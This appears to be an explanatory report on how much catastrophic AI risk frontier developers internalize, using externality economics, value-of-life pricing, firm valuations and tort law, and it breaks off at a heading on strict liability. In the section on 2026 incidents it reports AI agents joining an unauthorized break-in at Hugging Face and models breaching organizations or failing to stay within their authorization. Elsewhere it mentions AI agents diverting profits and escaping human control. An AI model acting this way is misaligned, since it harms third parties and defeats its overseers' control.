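# How much catastrophic AI risk a frontier developer internalizes

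## What it means for a developer to bear the cost of a catastrophe

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These models could contribute to very large losses, such as those from a pandemic that someone starts with a model's help, a long failure of power grids or payment systems, or AI systems that escape human control. The developer, its owners and its employees would suffer in such a catastrophe, but most of the loss would fall on people who had no say in building or releasing the model. Economists call a loss that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality. Self-interest gives the developer a reason to avoid only the part of the loss it bears itself, so predicting how cautious it will be without new laws requires estimating the size of that part.

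### One decision and the people who pay for it

Suppose a company has just finished training a model. It can release the model now, or spend another six months testing it and strengthening its safeguards.

Safety work and delays can set back both a developer and its customers. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, write that responsible development takes money and staff for testing, loses some performance to safety limits, and may forfeit a first-mover advantage. They add that this advantage may be weak or absent, since a company that comes second can learn from the front-runner's research. In a scenario from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a twelve-month safety pause delays every later milestone by a year, so customers wait a year longer for each improvement in service. *The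 Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a lab choosing how long to hold back a new system before release. The lab's best choice gets shorter as the cost of delay rises and longer with a bigger jump in capability.

By pausing, the company in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 60 percentage points if all the safety knowledge stays useful for later systems, and by about 44 points if only half of it does. These are large reductions, but the scenario starts from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which many people would dispute.

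If the company releases now and the catastrophe happens, the loss spreads over several groups:

- The firm loses sales and reputation, and pays whatever damages a court awards, as far as its money goes.
- Shareholders lose the value of their shares. Limited liability, the rule that shareholders lose at most what they invested whatever the company owes, protects the rest of their wealth.
- Founders and managers lose shares, position and standing.
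- Staff lose their jobs and often some equity. In the worst catastrophes they die, and so do the leaders.
- Everyone else bears the remainder.

"Everyone else" includes the direct victims and the taxpayers who, as Trout (2026) points out in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, may have to cover what an insolvent developer cannot. It also includes rival developers. Trout draws a comparison with nuclear power, where accidents such as Three Mile Island brought public backlash and regulatory scrutiny on the whole industry. People not yet born are also in the group, and Askell and colleagues note that they cannot penalize the company. Adding the firm's losses to its shareholders' losses would double-count them, because a dollar the firm pays is a dollar its shareholders lose.

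### The internalized share

A developer internalizes a cost when it bears that cost, whether through a tax, a damages award or a loss of customers, and so has a reason to consider it in advance. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) trace the idea of an externality to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that markets fail when people do not bear all the costs of their activities. One of his examples was factory smoke. Faivre and Cen hold that AI firms do not factor catastrophic risk into their decisions about release and scaling, but warn that the probability and expected harm of a catastrophe are inherently speculative.

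The internalized share is the fraction of a catastrophe's total cost that falls on the party whose decision risks it:

internalized share = cost that falls on the decider / total cost

The total includes the decider's own loss, so the share runs from 0, where others bear everything, to 1, where nobody else loses anything.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) gives the example of an AI system with a 0.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm on average, for an expected cost of $2 billion. If, for illustration, the developer has $50 billion and would lose all of it in the catastrophe, its own expected cost is 0.2 percent of $50 billion, or $100 million, which is 5 percent of the total. If six months of safety work would remove the risk but cost the firm $300 million, releasing now is cheaper for the firm, even though it puts $1.9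 billion of expected loss on other people.

The probability is in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, and 50 billion divided by 1 trillion is also 5 percent. One can therefore estimate the share without knowing how likely the catastrophe is, as long as the decider and everyone else would use the same probability. But a chief executive may underestimate the risk, and one who thinks it is a tenth of its actual size will count only a tenth of even the firm's own expected cost.

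*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) uses the same structure to model firms that deploy AI under the threat of security breaches. A breach with probability p costs the firm L and outsiders e × L, so the expected total cost is (1 + e) × p × L. The firm's share is 1/(1 + e), so the 5 percent above corresponds to e = 19.

The share includes only what the leader stands to lose, so a leader with a share near zero may still hold a model back out of concern for strangers. Askell and colleagues often treat companies as though only profit drove them, but they call this a kind of worst case and do not find it plausible, because the people who run and staff companies care what their products do to others.

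### Share and distortion

Whether the early release in the example is a mistake depends on who gains from it, which the share does not measure. Distortion here means how far the risk a party accepts exceeds the risk that would be best for everyone affected. A party that gets much of the benefit and bears little of the cost will accept too much risk, but one with an equally small share of both may choose well. For example, an engineer on a fixed salary who certifies a dam may lose little if it fails decades later, but she also gains little by certifying it early, so her pay gives her no reason to rush.

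In a May 2025 comment on the forum post *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, Matthew Barnett argued that AI developers have a greater personal stake in avoiding catastrophe than most critics think. He started from a model by the economist Chad Jones in which the same people enjoy the growth AI brings and face the extinction it might bring. An unsafe system that destroyed the world would kill the engineers and investors behind it. The main benefits, which Barnett takes to be higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would spread far beyond the first lab to build the technology. Each lab's private interests would then already overlap to a large extent with society's, and labs that press ahead would be disagreeing with their critics about facts and forecasts.

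This claim cannot be right about the share of the cost that a developer bears, since one investor's death is one among some eight billion. It makes more sense as a claim about distortion, because the investor's share of the benefits could be just as small. The claim is weaker for catastrophes short of extinction, in which the developer's people survive and keep what they have already earned. It also fits the release decision badly. A firm deciding whether to release now or in six months weighs the gains from being early, and some of those gains come from winning customers from rivals, which is worth a great deal to the firm but much less to society as a whole.

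In formal models, firms can use more AI than is best for society even when they already have reasons for restraint. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), private investors choose how much AI capacity to install, and AI agents may divert profits from the firms that use them. Extra capacity changes wages and common risk in ways that encourage more diversion. Individual investors don't account for this effect, so a small coordinated cut in capacity from the competitive level raises human welfare. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, a firm that fears for its own losses can deploy less AI than it would if there were no breaches, but still more than is best for society. Postponing a release is therefore only weak evidence that a developer bears anything close to the full cost of a catastrophe.

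### The firm, its people and the risk they add

People make a company's decisions, and each person bears a different share of the harm than the firm does. In the example above, a founder who owns 5 percent of the $50 billion developer would lose $2.5 billion, or 0.25 percent of the total harm. An engineer with $2 million of equity would lose two millionths of the total. The relevant figure depends on the decision, since the chief executive influences the release date, while the engineer mostly decides whether to keep working there.

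Total risk is the probability of a catastrophe from any source. Marginal risk is how much a developer's action adds to that probability. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent when a company releases its model and 9.8 percent when it waits, the marginal risk of the release is 0.2 percentage points, and only that difference is relevant to the choice.

To an individual employee, it can seem that working at a frontier developer adds nothing to the risk of catastrophe. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, describes an OpenAI researcher who recognizes the danger. If she left, the company would probably destroy the world anyway, and if OpenAI closed, Google would do it. If she stays, she earns a six- or seven-figure salary and, should everyone survive, perhaps some power and fame. *Making Sense of the Death Race* calls this kind of explanation somewhat overdone,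 but includes it in part because some people at AI labs say that a race to the bottom is inevitable and that they might as well join in.

### Three reference cases

The share changes greatly with the size of the catastrophe, so an estimate needs fixed cases to work with.

A 20 billion dollar accident is large but has precedents. Trout puts the cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly 10 billion dollars worldwide, and that of the 2024 CrowdStrike software outage at tens of billions. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for an AI insurance market, private insurers could cover catastrophes in the low tens of billions, but doing so would strain them.

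The coronavirus pandemic, which most people survived, cost the United States alone an estimated 16 trillion dollars. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites this estimate alongside the 125 billion dollars of damage from Hurricane Katrina and concludes that no AI firm by itself is likely to have the money for losses on this scale. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages for which it is liable.

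In the remaining case, human extinction, nobody survives to claim or pay damages, and the people who took the risk die along with everyone else.

A developer worth $50 billion could pay for all of a $20 billion accident if a court ordered it to. In a $16 trillion disaster, it could bear at most about 0.3 percent of the cost, even if it lost everything. In an extinction, its wealth hardly matters, and the share of the loss it bears depends on how one weighs a few thousand lives inside the company against eight billion outside it.

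### Where the question came from

Askell and colleagues asked why AI companies might spend too little on safety. They argued that market forces, liability law and regulation give companies in most industries reasons to make products safe, but that these incentives can fail to protect people outside the transaction. Their example is a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault, which could have endangered pedestrians as well as the people in the cars. They expected the problem to be worse with AI. A system with a faulty objective in critical infrastructure could harm a large part of society that had never dealt with the developer. Other harms, such as a loss of trust in online sources, would be too diffuse to attribute to one company.

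Askell and colleagues also asked why drug companies, which want to reach the market early too, do not race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market pressure have already made established industries internalize more of the cost of failure. In one footnote, they add that a company whose expected losses are capped at its ability to pay may give too little weight to the worst outcomes. In another, they note that a disaster wide enough to hit the company or its own customers is no longer a pure externality, though the company may still underweight it.

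*Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), an AI Impacts page written primarily by the researcher Katja Grace, applied the argument to extinction. Grace asks why someone who strongly wants humanity to survive might still deploy a dangerous system. In her example, a person must either deploy the largest model yet or try to call the project off. They believe that models threaten humanity's existence at some scale, but see only a 1 percent chance that this model does. They value humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their career, so a 1 percent chance of losing that future matters less to them than losing a tenth of their career. If calling the project off would harm their career by more than that, they go ahead, without counting anyone else's stake in the future.

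The example is invented, and it is unclear how many real leaders resemble this person. Grace expects such situations to be common, partly because the harm might arrive decades after the decision and people often value future benefits to strangers less than immediate benefits to themselves. She adds that the downside seems smaller still to someone who expects others to take the same risk anyway.

Legal scholars have since asked how far the courts could raise the developer's share. Weil sees the core policy problem of frontier AI as the risks that developers do not bear, and proposes to make developers pay for them through liability. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that the common law of torts, under which injured people sue for compensation, will largely govern frontier development while advance regulation remains weak. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability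 for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* is a guide to the same law for developers and policymakers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurance reduces harm even though insured firms have less reason to be careful.

Economists have modeled the gap between the total loss from a catastrophe and the part a developer bears. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a "priced liability wedge" for the degree to which unverified risk affects a firm's profits. As the wedge approaches zero, spending on checking what AI agents do falls towards the minimum feasible. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which a catastrophe would ruin both players. If each would lose D, the total loss is 2D, so a player who counts its own loss in full still counts only half the total and deploys too early. The model leaves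 out everyone except the two players, and including harm to others would make that share smaller.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the mismatch between companies' incentives and the socially best level of precaution as a market failure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgments, describes a similar mismatch in the choice between releasing and waiting: a developer that slows down to invest in safety loses ground to competitors, while the benefits go to society at large.

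To turn these arguments into a number for a particular developer, we start with the size of the loss in each reference case and the part the firm would bear before anyone sues. We then estimate the damages a court would order and how much the firm and its insurers could pay. Next, we divide the firm's loss among shareholders, founders and managers, and consider that leaders and staff could also lose their own lives. We then account for how likely these people say a catastrophe is, and how much of the risk a developer counts as its own when rivals are close behind. Finally, we combine the parts and judge how reliable the resulting estimates are.

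## The size of the loss and the firm's share of it before any lawsuit

### Pricing the accident and the disaster

A $20 billion accident costs about as much as one damaging hurricane. *Hurricane Costs*, from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, puts the average cost of tropical cyclones that have cost at least $1 billion since 1980 at $22.8 billion. NOAA's *Costliest U.S. Tropical Cyclones* lists Hurricane Ivan, in 2004, at $20.5 billion and Hurricane Katrina at $125 billion in 2005 prices, the figure Friedman uses for comparison. In 2024 prices Katrina cost $200 billion, ten times as much as the $20 billion accident.

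These totals include insured and uninsured damage but exclude the value of lives lost. Economists measure that with the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is based on how much money people give up to slightly lower their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a VSL of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Hurricane Maria cost $115.2 billion in 2024 prices and killed more than 2,900 people. At $14.2 million each, those deaths add about $41 billion to the loss. An AI accident that killed 1,400 people would cause a loss of about $20 billion even if it damaged no property.

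The $16 trillion figure for COVID-19 comes from *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (Cutler and Summers, 2020). Cutler and Summers made the estimate in October 2020, while the pandemic was still spreading, and assumed that the United States would largely contain it within a year. Almost half of the total, $7.6 trillion, is output that the Congressional Budget Office expected the country to lose over a decade. The rest is harm to health: $4.4 trillion for 625,000 early deaths, $2.6 trillion for lasting illness among survivors and $1.6 trillion for depression and anxiety.

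Cutler and Summers used $7 million per life and called this conservative. With the Department of Transportation's value of $11.6 million for 2020, the deaths and lasting illness would cost $11.5 trillion instead of $6.9 trillion, and the total would be close to $21 trillion.

Eighteen months later, IFP's *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (2022) repeated the estimate with better data and again got about $16 trillion, within a range of $10 trillion to $22 trillion. The two totals match partly by luck. The economy had recovered much faster than forecasters expected, so lost output was only $1.3 trillion to $2.4 trillion. But more people had died, and IFP put the damage to mental health at $2.3 trillion to $6.3 trillion. It also added lost schooling and the economic drag from the taxes that will pay for relief spending.

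Both estimates cover only the United States. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people worldwide, about 1.3 million of them American, so a similar pandemic that began with an AI model's help would cost the world more than $16 trillion. The reference case is therefore a moderate version of such a disaster, and a developer would bear a smaller share of the worldwide cost than of the $16 trillion.

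### Pricing extinction

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Chad Jones, whose earlier model of growth and extinction was Barnett's starting point, applies VSL to the risk that AI kills everyone. He starts from a value of $10 million per American life, so an average American should be willing to pay 1 percent of that, or $100,000, to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. This is more than a year's output per person, about $85,000, but the payment protects all the person's remaining years. If the danger lies ten to twenty years ahead, the payment works out at 5 to 10 percent of income a year.

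How much a society should actually spend also depends on whether spending works. Jones models one representative person who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the best level of spending,

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, δ is the probability of extinction, and v is the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With η at 0.01, δ at 1 percent and v at 180 ($10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000), the right-hand side is 1.8 percent.

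Jones regards these inputs as cautious. In his full model, the best level of spending to reduce the risk is 15.8 percent of output a year under the baseline assumptions, and it averages 8.1 percent over 10 million simulations with varied assumptions. In about a third of the simulations the best level is zero, because the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it.

The representative person stands for all of society and so bears the whole loss. If a developer counted only a thousandth of the value at stake, the right-hand side of the formula would be 0.0018 percent, and the developer would spend almost nothing. Jones concludes that the actions of AI labs carry "huge externalities" and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly Pareto inefficient, meaning another arrangement could make some people better off and nobody worse off.

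The dollar loss from extinction is the value of a statistical life (VSL) multiplied by the roughly 8.2 billion people alive. At a US value of $10 million each, the total is $82 quadrillion ($82,000 trillion). But most people are much poorer than Americans and can pay less for safety. OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* pools 3,870 estimates from 49 countries to measure how VSL changes with income. Most of its results imply that VSL is about 1 percent higher, or slightly more, when income is 1 percent higher.

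If VSL rises in proportion to income, it is the same multiple of output per person in every country. The American VSL is about 118 times American output per person, so the world total is about 118 times world output. World output is about $117 trillion a year at market exchange rates, which makes the total roughly $14 quadrillion, or an average of $1.7 million per person.

| Method | Total loss from extinction |
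|---|---|
| $14.2 million for everyone | $116 quadrillion |
| $10 million for everyone | $82 quadrillion |
| $10 million for Americans, adjusted for income elsewhere | $14 quadrillion |
| Adjusted for income, plus one future generation | $41 quadrillion |
| $10 million for everyone, plus one future generation | $246 quadrillion |

The adjusted figure is less certain than the table suggests. The OECD estimates imply that VSL rises by about 0.5 to 1.5 percent for each 1 percent rise in income. If everyone had the world's average income, the total would be about $34 quadrillion using the 0.5 percent estimate and $6 quadrillion using the 1.5 percent estimate. Most of the adjustment also comes from lower-income populations, whose values researchers know less about, according to *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019). And the adjustment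 measures what people can afford, so someone who thinks every death is equally bad should use one value for everyone.

Counting future people can raise the total loss much further. Jones assumes that a newborn's life is worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, so counting one future generation as large as the present one triples the loss, and counting N of them multiplies it by 1 + 2N. A trillion future people, or about 120 such generations, would multiply it by more than 240. Jones's case for large spending doesn't depend on counting future people, because his baseline result for spending is already 15.8 percent of output without them. It rises to 29.5 percent with one future generation.

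### Where the value of a statistical life strains

*The value of a statistical life* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2019) describes VSL as a local tradeoff rate between money and the risk of death. Researchers mostly observe it where risks are small, as when a slightly more dangerous job pays slightly more. A worker who accepts an extra $1,000 a year for an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death has a VSL of $10 million, but would not agree to certain death for that amount. The worker also couldn't pay $10 million to avoid certain death, since forty years of average American consumption come to about $2.2 million.

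For large risks, people can pay no more than their wealth to avoid the risk, but the amount they would demand to accept it rises without limit. Multiplying VSL by the world's population gives a number somewhere between the two. Even the income-adjusted figure of $14 quadrillion is nearly 30 times the world's total household wealth of roughly $500 trillion.

VSL is more reliable for small changes in extinction risk. The early release in the previous section added 0.2 percentage points to that risk. At income-adjusted values, this costs the average person about $3,400, or a quarter of a year's income, and the world about $28 trillion. At the American value of $10 million for everyone, it costs each person $20,000, more than the average person earns in a year. If VSL is meant to reflect what people would actually pay, the American value is too high for the rest of the world even for a change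 this small.

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raises the further objection that extinction may differ from a very large number of separate deaths. Extinction would end institutions, knowledge and every later generation, none of which a person considers when deciding whether to take a dangerous job. On the other hand, some of the losses in the COVID-19 estimates, such as grief and lasting illness, occur only if there are survivors. Lashkari also asks about catastrophes that do not end in death, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power, and VSL cannot value these.

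Officials disagree about whether to price lives at all. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on lives saved by new clean-air rules for fine particles and ozone. According to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026), the agency considered its past valuations too uncertain.

The totals in the table differ by a factor of nearly twenty, but each is thousands of times larger than any company's value, so this uncertainty matters less for the developer's share than it seems.

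### What the firm can lose on its own account

A developer that causes a catastrophe loses money even if nobody sues. Customers may cancel, especially businesses that have given its models access to their own systems. Researchers can leave for a rival within weeks. Investors will want a larger stake for the same money, and governments can withdraw contracts, order a model off the market or refuse permits for data centers. All of these lower the profits that investors expect, and therefore the firm's market value. The most its owners can lose in this way is the firm's entire market value. The amount of cash and insurance the firm has will matter once victims try to collect.

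The leading firms are now worth far more than the hypothetical $50 billion developer in the previous section. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* that OpenAI was seeking new funding in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, first passed a market value of $4 trillion in January 2026. Anthropic's February 2026 funding round valued it at $380 billion, but that figure is probably much too low now, because Reuters reported in August that the company's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion. At the ratio of value to revenue that OpenAI is seeking, Anthropic would be worth about $1.3 trillion.

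| Firm | Market value | Compared with a $20 billion accident | Share of a $16 trillion disaster | Share of extinction at $14 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.4 trillion | 70 times the loss | 8.8% | 0.01% |
| Anthropic | $380 billion | 19 times the loss | 2.4% | 0.003% |
| Alphabet | $4 trillion | 200 times the loss | 25% | 0.03% |

The percentages are upper limits, because they assume the firm loses everything. Alphabet might well survive a disaster that began with one of its models, since search and advertising bring in most of its profit. Even a very large developer is worth little compared with the economy it puts at risk. OpenAI's value equals about 1.2 percent of a year's world output and 0.3 percent of world household wealth.

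In the $20 billion accident, a fall of only 1.4 percent in OpenAI's value, or 0.5 percent in Alphabet's, would equal the entire harm. Share prices often move by more than that in a day. Some of the firm's loss would come from customers moving to rivals, which hurts OpenAI but does little harm to society. The firm's private loss can therefore exceed the total harm, although the internalized share, which leaves out such transfers, cannot exceed 1. For accidents of this size, lost business could be enough to make a developer careful, if customers and investors react.

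A company's market value is what investors expect it to earn, discounted for delay and risk. The usual error in these estimates is to count market value and future profits as separate losses. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a firm that will earn $70 billion a year forever is worth $1.4 trillion. If an accident closes it, the owners lose $1.4 trillion, which already includes the lost $70 billion a year. Lost customers, departing staff and higher financing costs also reduce the firm's value, so adding them to the fall in value counts them twice. A founder who privately expects the firm to be worth $5 trillion can use that figure as the amount at stake instead of the market value.

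### The firm's share of the benefits

Bearing a small share of the loss distorts a firm's decision only if the firm receives a larger share of the benefits. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus compared profits with productivity growth in American business from 1948 to 2001 and estimated that innovators kept about 2 percent of the social value of their innovations. Competitors copy a new product, its price falls, and customers receive most of the benefit. If OpenAI also kept 2 percent, a value of $1.4 trillion would correspond to about $70 trillion of benefits to society as a whole.

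Suppose a project brings a total benefit B and has a probability p of a catastrophe that costs C. Society gains on average if p is below B/C. A firm that receives a share b of the benefit and bears a share c of the cost gains if b × B is more than p × c × C, so it will go ahead whenever p is below

(b / c) × (B / C)

The firm accepts b/c times as much risk as is best for everyone. For extinction, with b at 2 percent and c at 0.01 percent, it accepts 200 times the best level. That figure leaves out the value its leaders put on their own lives. For the $16 trillion disaster, c could be as high as 8.8 percent, and the firm would then accept less than a quarter of the best level. But if the disaster destroyed only a tenth of the firm's value, the firm would accept about 2.3 times the best level.

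Nordhaus's 2 percent is an average over half a century and a whole economy, so it may not fit a frontier developer. If three or four firms lead the market, each could capture more of the benefit. The figure fits a single release decision even less well, because sales taken from rivals could make the firm's gain larger than society's and put b above 1. The 2 percent is more useful for judging whether developers have good reasons to build the technology at all than when they release a particular model.

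### What the 2026 incidents cost the developers

Events in the summer of 2026 provide some evidence of how strongly customers and investors react. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

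OpenAI's sales do not seem to have suffered. Its annualized revenue was above $40 billion in mid-August, when its role was already public (The Business Times, 2026, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). By late September the figure was near $70 billion, according to unnamed sources (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). OpenAI was also seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which investors had not yet paid. Still, it probably would not have asked for 60 percent more than in March if it had expected investors to punish it.

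The visible effect on OpenAI was delay. It paused part of its training for two weeks in August and later shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorization in internal tests. At $70 billion a year, two weeks of revenue is $2.7 billion, or 0.2 percent of $1.4 trillion. The August pause probably cost less than that, because OpenAI kept selling its existing models throughout. The shelved release could cost more if customers leave for a better model.

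There is even less to measure for the other developers. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations, and reported a fourth incident in September. It paused some of its riskier training for several weeks but released two new models in September. The $65 billion revenue figure is for the end of July, too early to show any reaction from customers. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. Google restricted initial access to its Gemini 4 Argon model, which may reflect caution or limited capacity.

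Governments have mostly responded with inquiries. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several labs, and Senator Josh Hawley has opened a probe of OpenAI. Six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on September 29, but it is voluntary, so a firm that breaks it doesn't automatically lose permission to operate.

The incidents are too small to show that the market does not punish unsafe developers at all. In September Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, so even if the attack had destroyed the company, the loss of market value would have been below the $20 billion of the reference accident. The actual damage was far smaller, and a working market would be expected to react mildly to mild harm. Fast growth can also hide lost customers, since nobody knows how much OpenAI would have sold without the break-in. Businesses that wanted to leave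 OpenAI in August also had no obviously safer supplier, because Anthropic had just disclosed breaches of its own.

### Damage to the rest of the industry

An accident can also hurt developers that had no part in it. In March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but it never ran again, and the cleanup lasted until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. The owner's other reactor there, which was undamaged, stayed shut until 1985. Over the following years, utilities across the United States cancelled dozens of planned reactors. The accident explains only part of the cancellations, because orders had been falling since the mid-1970s as construction costs rose and electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had forecast.

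When an accident also lowers the value of rival firms, the developer internalizes a smaller share of the total loss. Suppose an AI accident at Anthropic did $20 billion of direct damage, and the rules and public distrust that followed cut the combined value of OpenAI and Alphabet by 5 percent, or $270 billion. If that $270 billion were a real loss, and not business that moved elsewhere, Anthropic would bear about 7 percent of the total even if it paid for all of the direct damage itself.

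The rivals could also gain from the accident if customers blamed only Anthropic and switched to them. This is more likely when the cause is a mistake that other firms clearly avoid, such as a missing safeguard. It is less likely when several developers have had similar failures within a few months, as they did in 2026, because the public has more reason to distrust the technology as a whole.

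## Whether a court would make the developer pay

Customers and investors barely reacted to the incidents of 2026, so the damages a court might order could give a developer a stronger reason for caution. Let q be the fraction of the total harm for which a court would hold the developer liable, whether or not the developer has the money:

q = chance that the court finds the developer liable × its share of the award × part of the harm that the law compensates

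If the court is 50 percent likely to find the developer liable, would make it pay the whole award, and can compensate 80 percent of the harm, q is 0.4.

No court has ruled on an AI catastrophe, so any estimate of q has to draw on cases about drugs, guns and stolen anthrax, and on recent suits over chatbots. A RAND primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey covers both models that cause large-scale harm themselves and models that people use to cause it. The difference has a large effect on q, because a developer has more defenses when a criminal did the damage.

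### What a claimant must show

According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today. Under negligence, a developer has to pay only if it took less care than the law required. A claimant must show that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm the law compensates.

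When a model itself injures someone, the victim can usually show that the developer owed a duty of care, since anyone who creates a risk of physical harm normally owes reasonable care to the people at risk. Courts are more hesitant to find a duty when a criminal directly causes the harm. They have held that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licenses, because selling cars is an ordinary activity even though some buyers will drive badly. But in 2008 the Florida Supreme Court held that an organization that keeps anthrax must guard against someone stealing it to kill people.

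An AI catastrophe could resemble either case. If thieves took a dangerous model from a developer that had protected it poorly, the anthrax case would be a close precedent. Ramakrishnan also imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a crypto wallet, and he thinks the developer should not owe damages merely for having released it. A model that gives a paying customer real help with a pathogen falls between these two examples, and the outcome would be hard to predict. Some people in the industry seem to think that developers should owe nothing for misuse, a position Ramakrishnan calls indefensible.

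To prove breach, the claimant must persuade a jury that a reasonably careful developer would have acted differently. Nobody has settled how long a careful developer would test a frontier model, or how much remaining risk it may accept. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many labs reveal too little about their safety measures, testing and governance for outsiders to establish liability. Expert witnesses may also be scarce, because many people who understand frontier models used to work for the developers, and some probably still own shares in them or depend on them for access.

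The chatbot suits suggest that claimants can still find careless conduct to allege. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him, claims that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a day before Google. OpenAI responds that it tested the model thoroughly and that the model passed. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from a model's egregious behavior alone, which would make such cases easier to bring. Courts already allow this inference for some accidents, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window.

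Weil argues that developers aren't liable in negligence for harmful behavior that nobody knows how to predict or prevent, since there is no precaution they should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model at all can be negligent. In 2014 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that has defended itself by arguing that its model's behavior was unpredictable, and thinks one that did would risk punitive damages. His argument is convincing if the developer knew that releasing the model was dangerous, but weaker if the model had passed every test the industry had.

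### Tracing the harm to one developer

Causation may be the hardest part to prove in a large disaster. The claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the developer's carelessness, not just that the developer was careless and its model contributed to the harm. If a developer skipped a month of testing, the claimant has to show that the extra month would have revealed the problem and changed the release. Weil argues that the opacity of AI models may make this difficult.

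Ramakrishnan answers that courts relax the standard of proof when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claimants. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Judges are also more lenient about causation when the evidence of negligence is strong.

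This leniency helps less if nobody knows which model the attacker used. A developer that serves its model over the internet can log how people use it, but one that posts the model for anyone to download cannot. Posting the model carries a greater risk of misuse and makes that misuse harder to trace, so the causation rule makes liability less likely for the more dangerous choice. An attacker might also combine several models, using one to plan and another to write code. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let women harmed by the drug DES seek damages from its makers in proportion to their market shares, because the women could not tell whose pills their mothers had taken. The pills were interchangeable, but AI models differ in what they can do and how well their developers protect them.

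A developer that loses in court may owe only part of the award. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview by Daniel Filan, Weil considers a model that one company trains, another adapts and a third sells. Many states apply joint and several liability, under which the victim can collect the full award from any liable party, which must then recover the others' shares itself. In other states, each party owes only a share based on its fault. If a bioterrorist is mostly to blame, the developer could owe a small share in those states but have to pay the full award under joint and several liability.

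The law also leaves much of the harm uncompensated. When a claimant has suffered no physical injury or property damage, negligence law compensates lost income or emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. Lost output, depression and anxiety make up 57 percent of Cutler and Summers's estimate of the harm from COVID-19, and deaths and lasting illness make up the other 43 percent. Weil told Filan that tort awards for a death tend to be below the value of a statistical life, largely because they ignore what the life was worth to the person who lost it. If courts compensated only deaths and lasting illness, and awarded half as much per death as Cutler and Summers assumed, only about 30 percent of the harm would be compensable.

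### Strict and product liability

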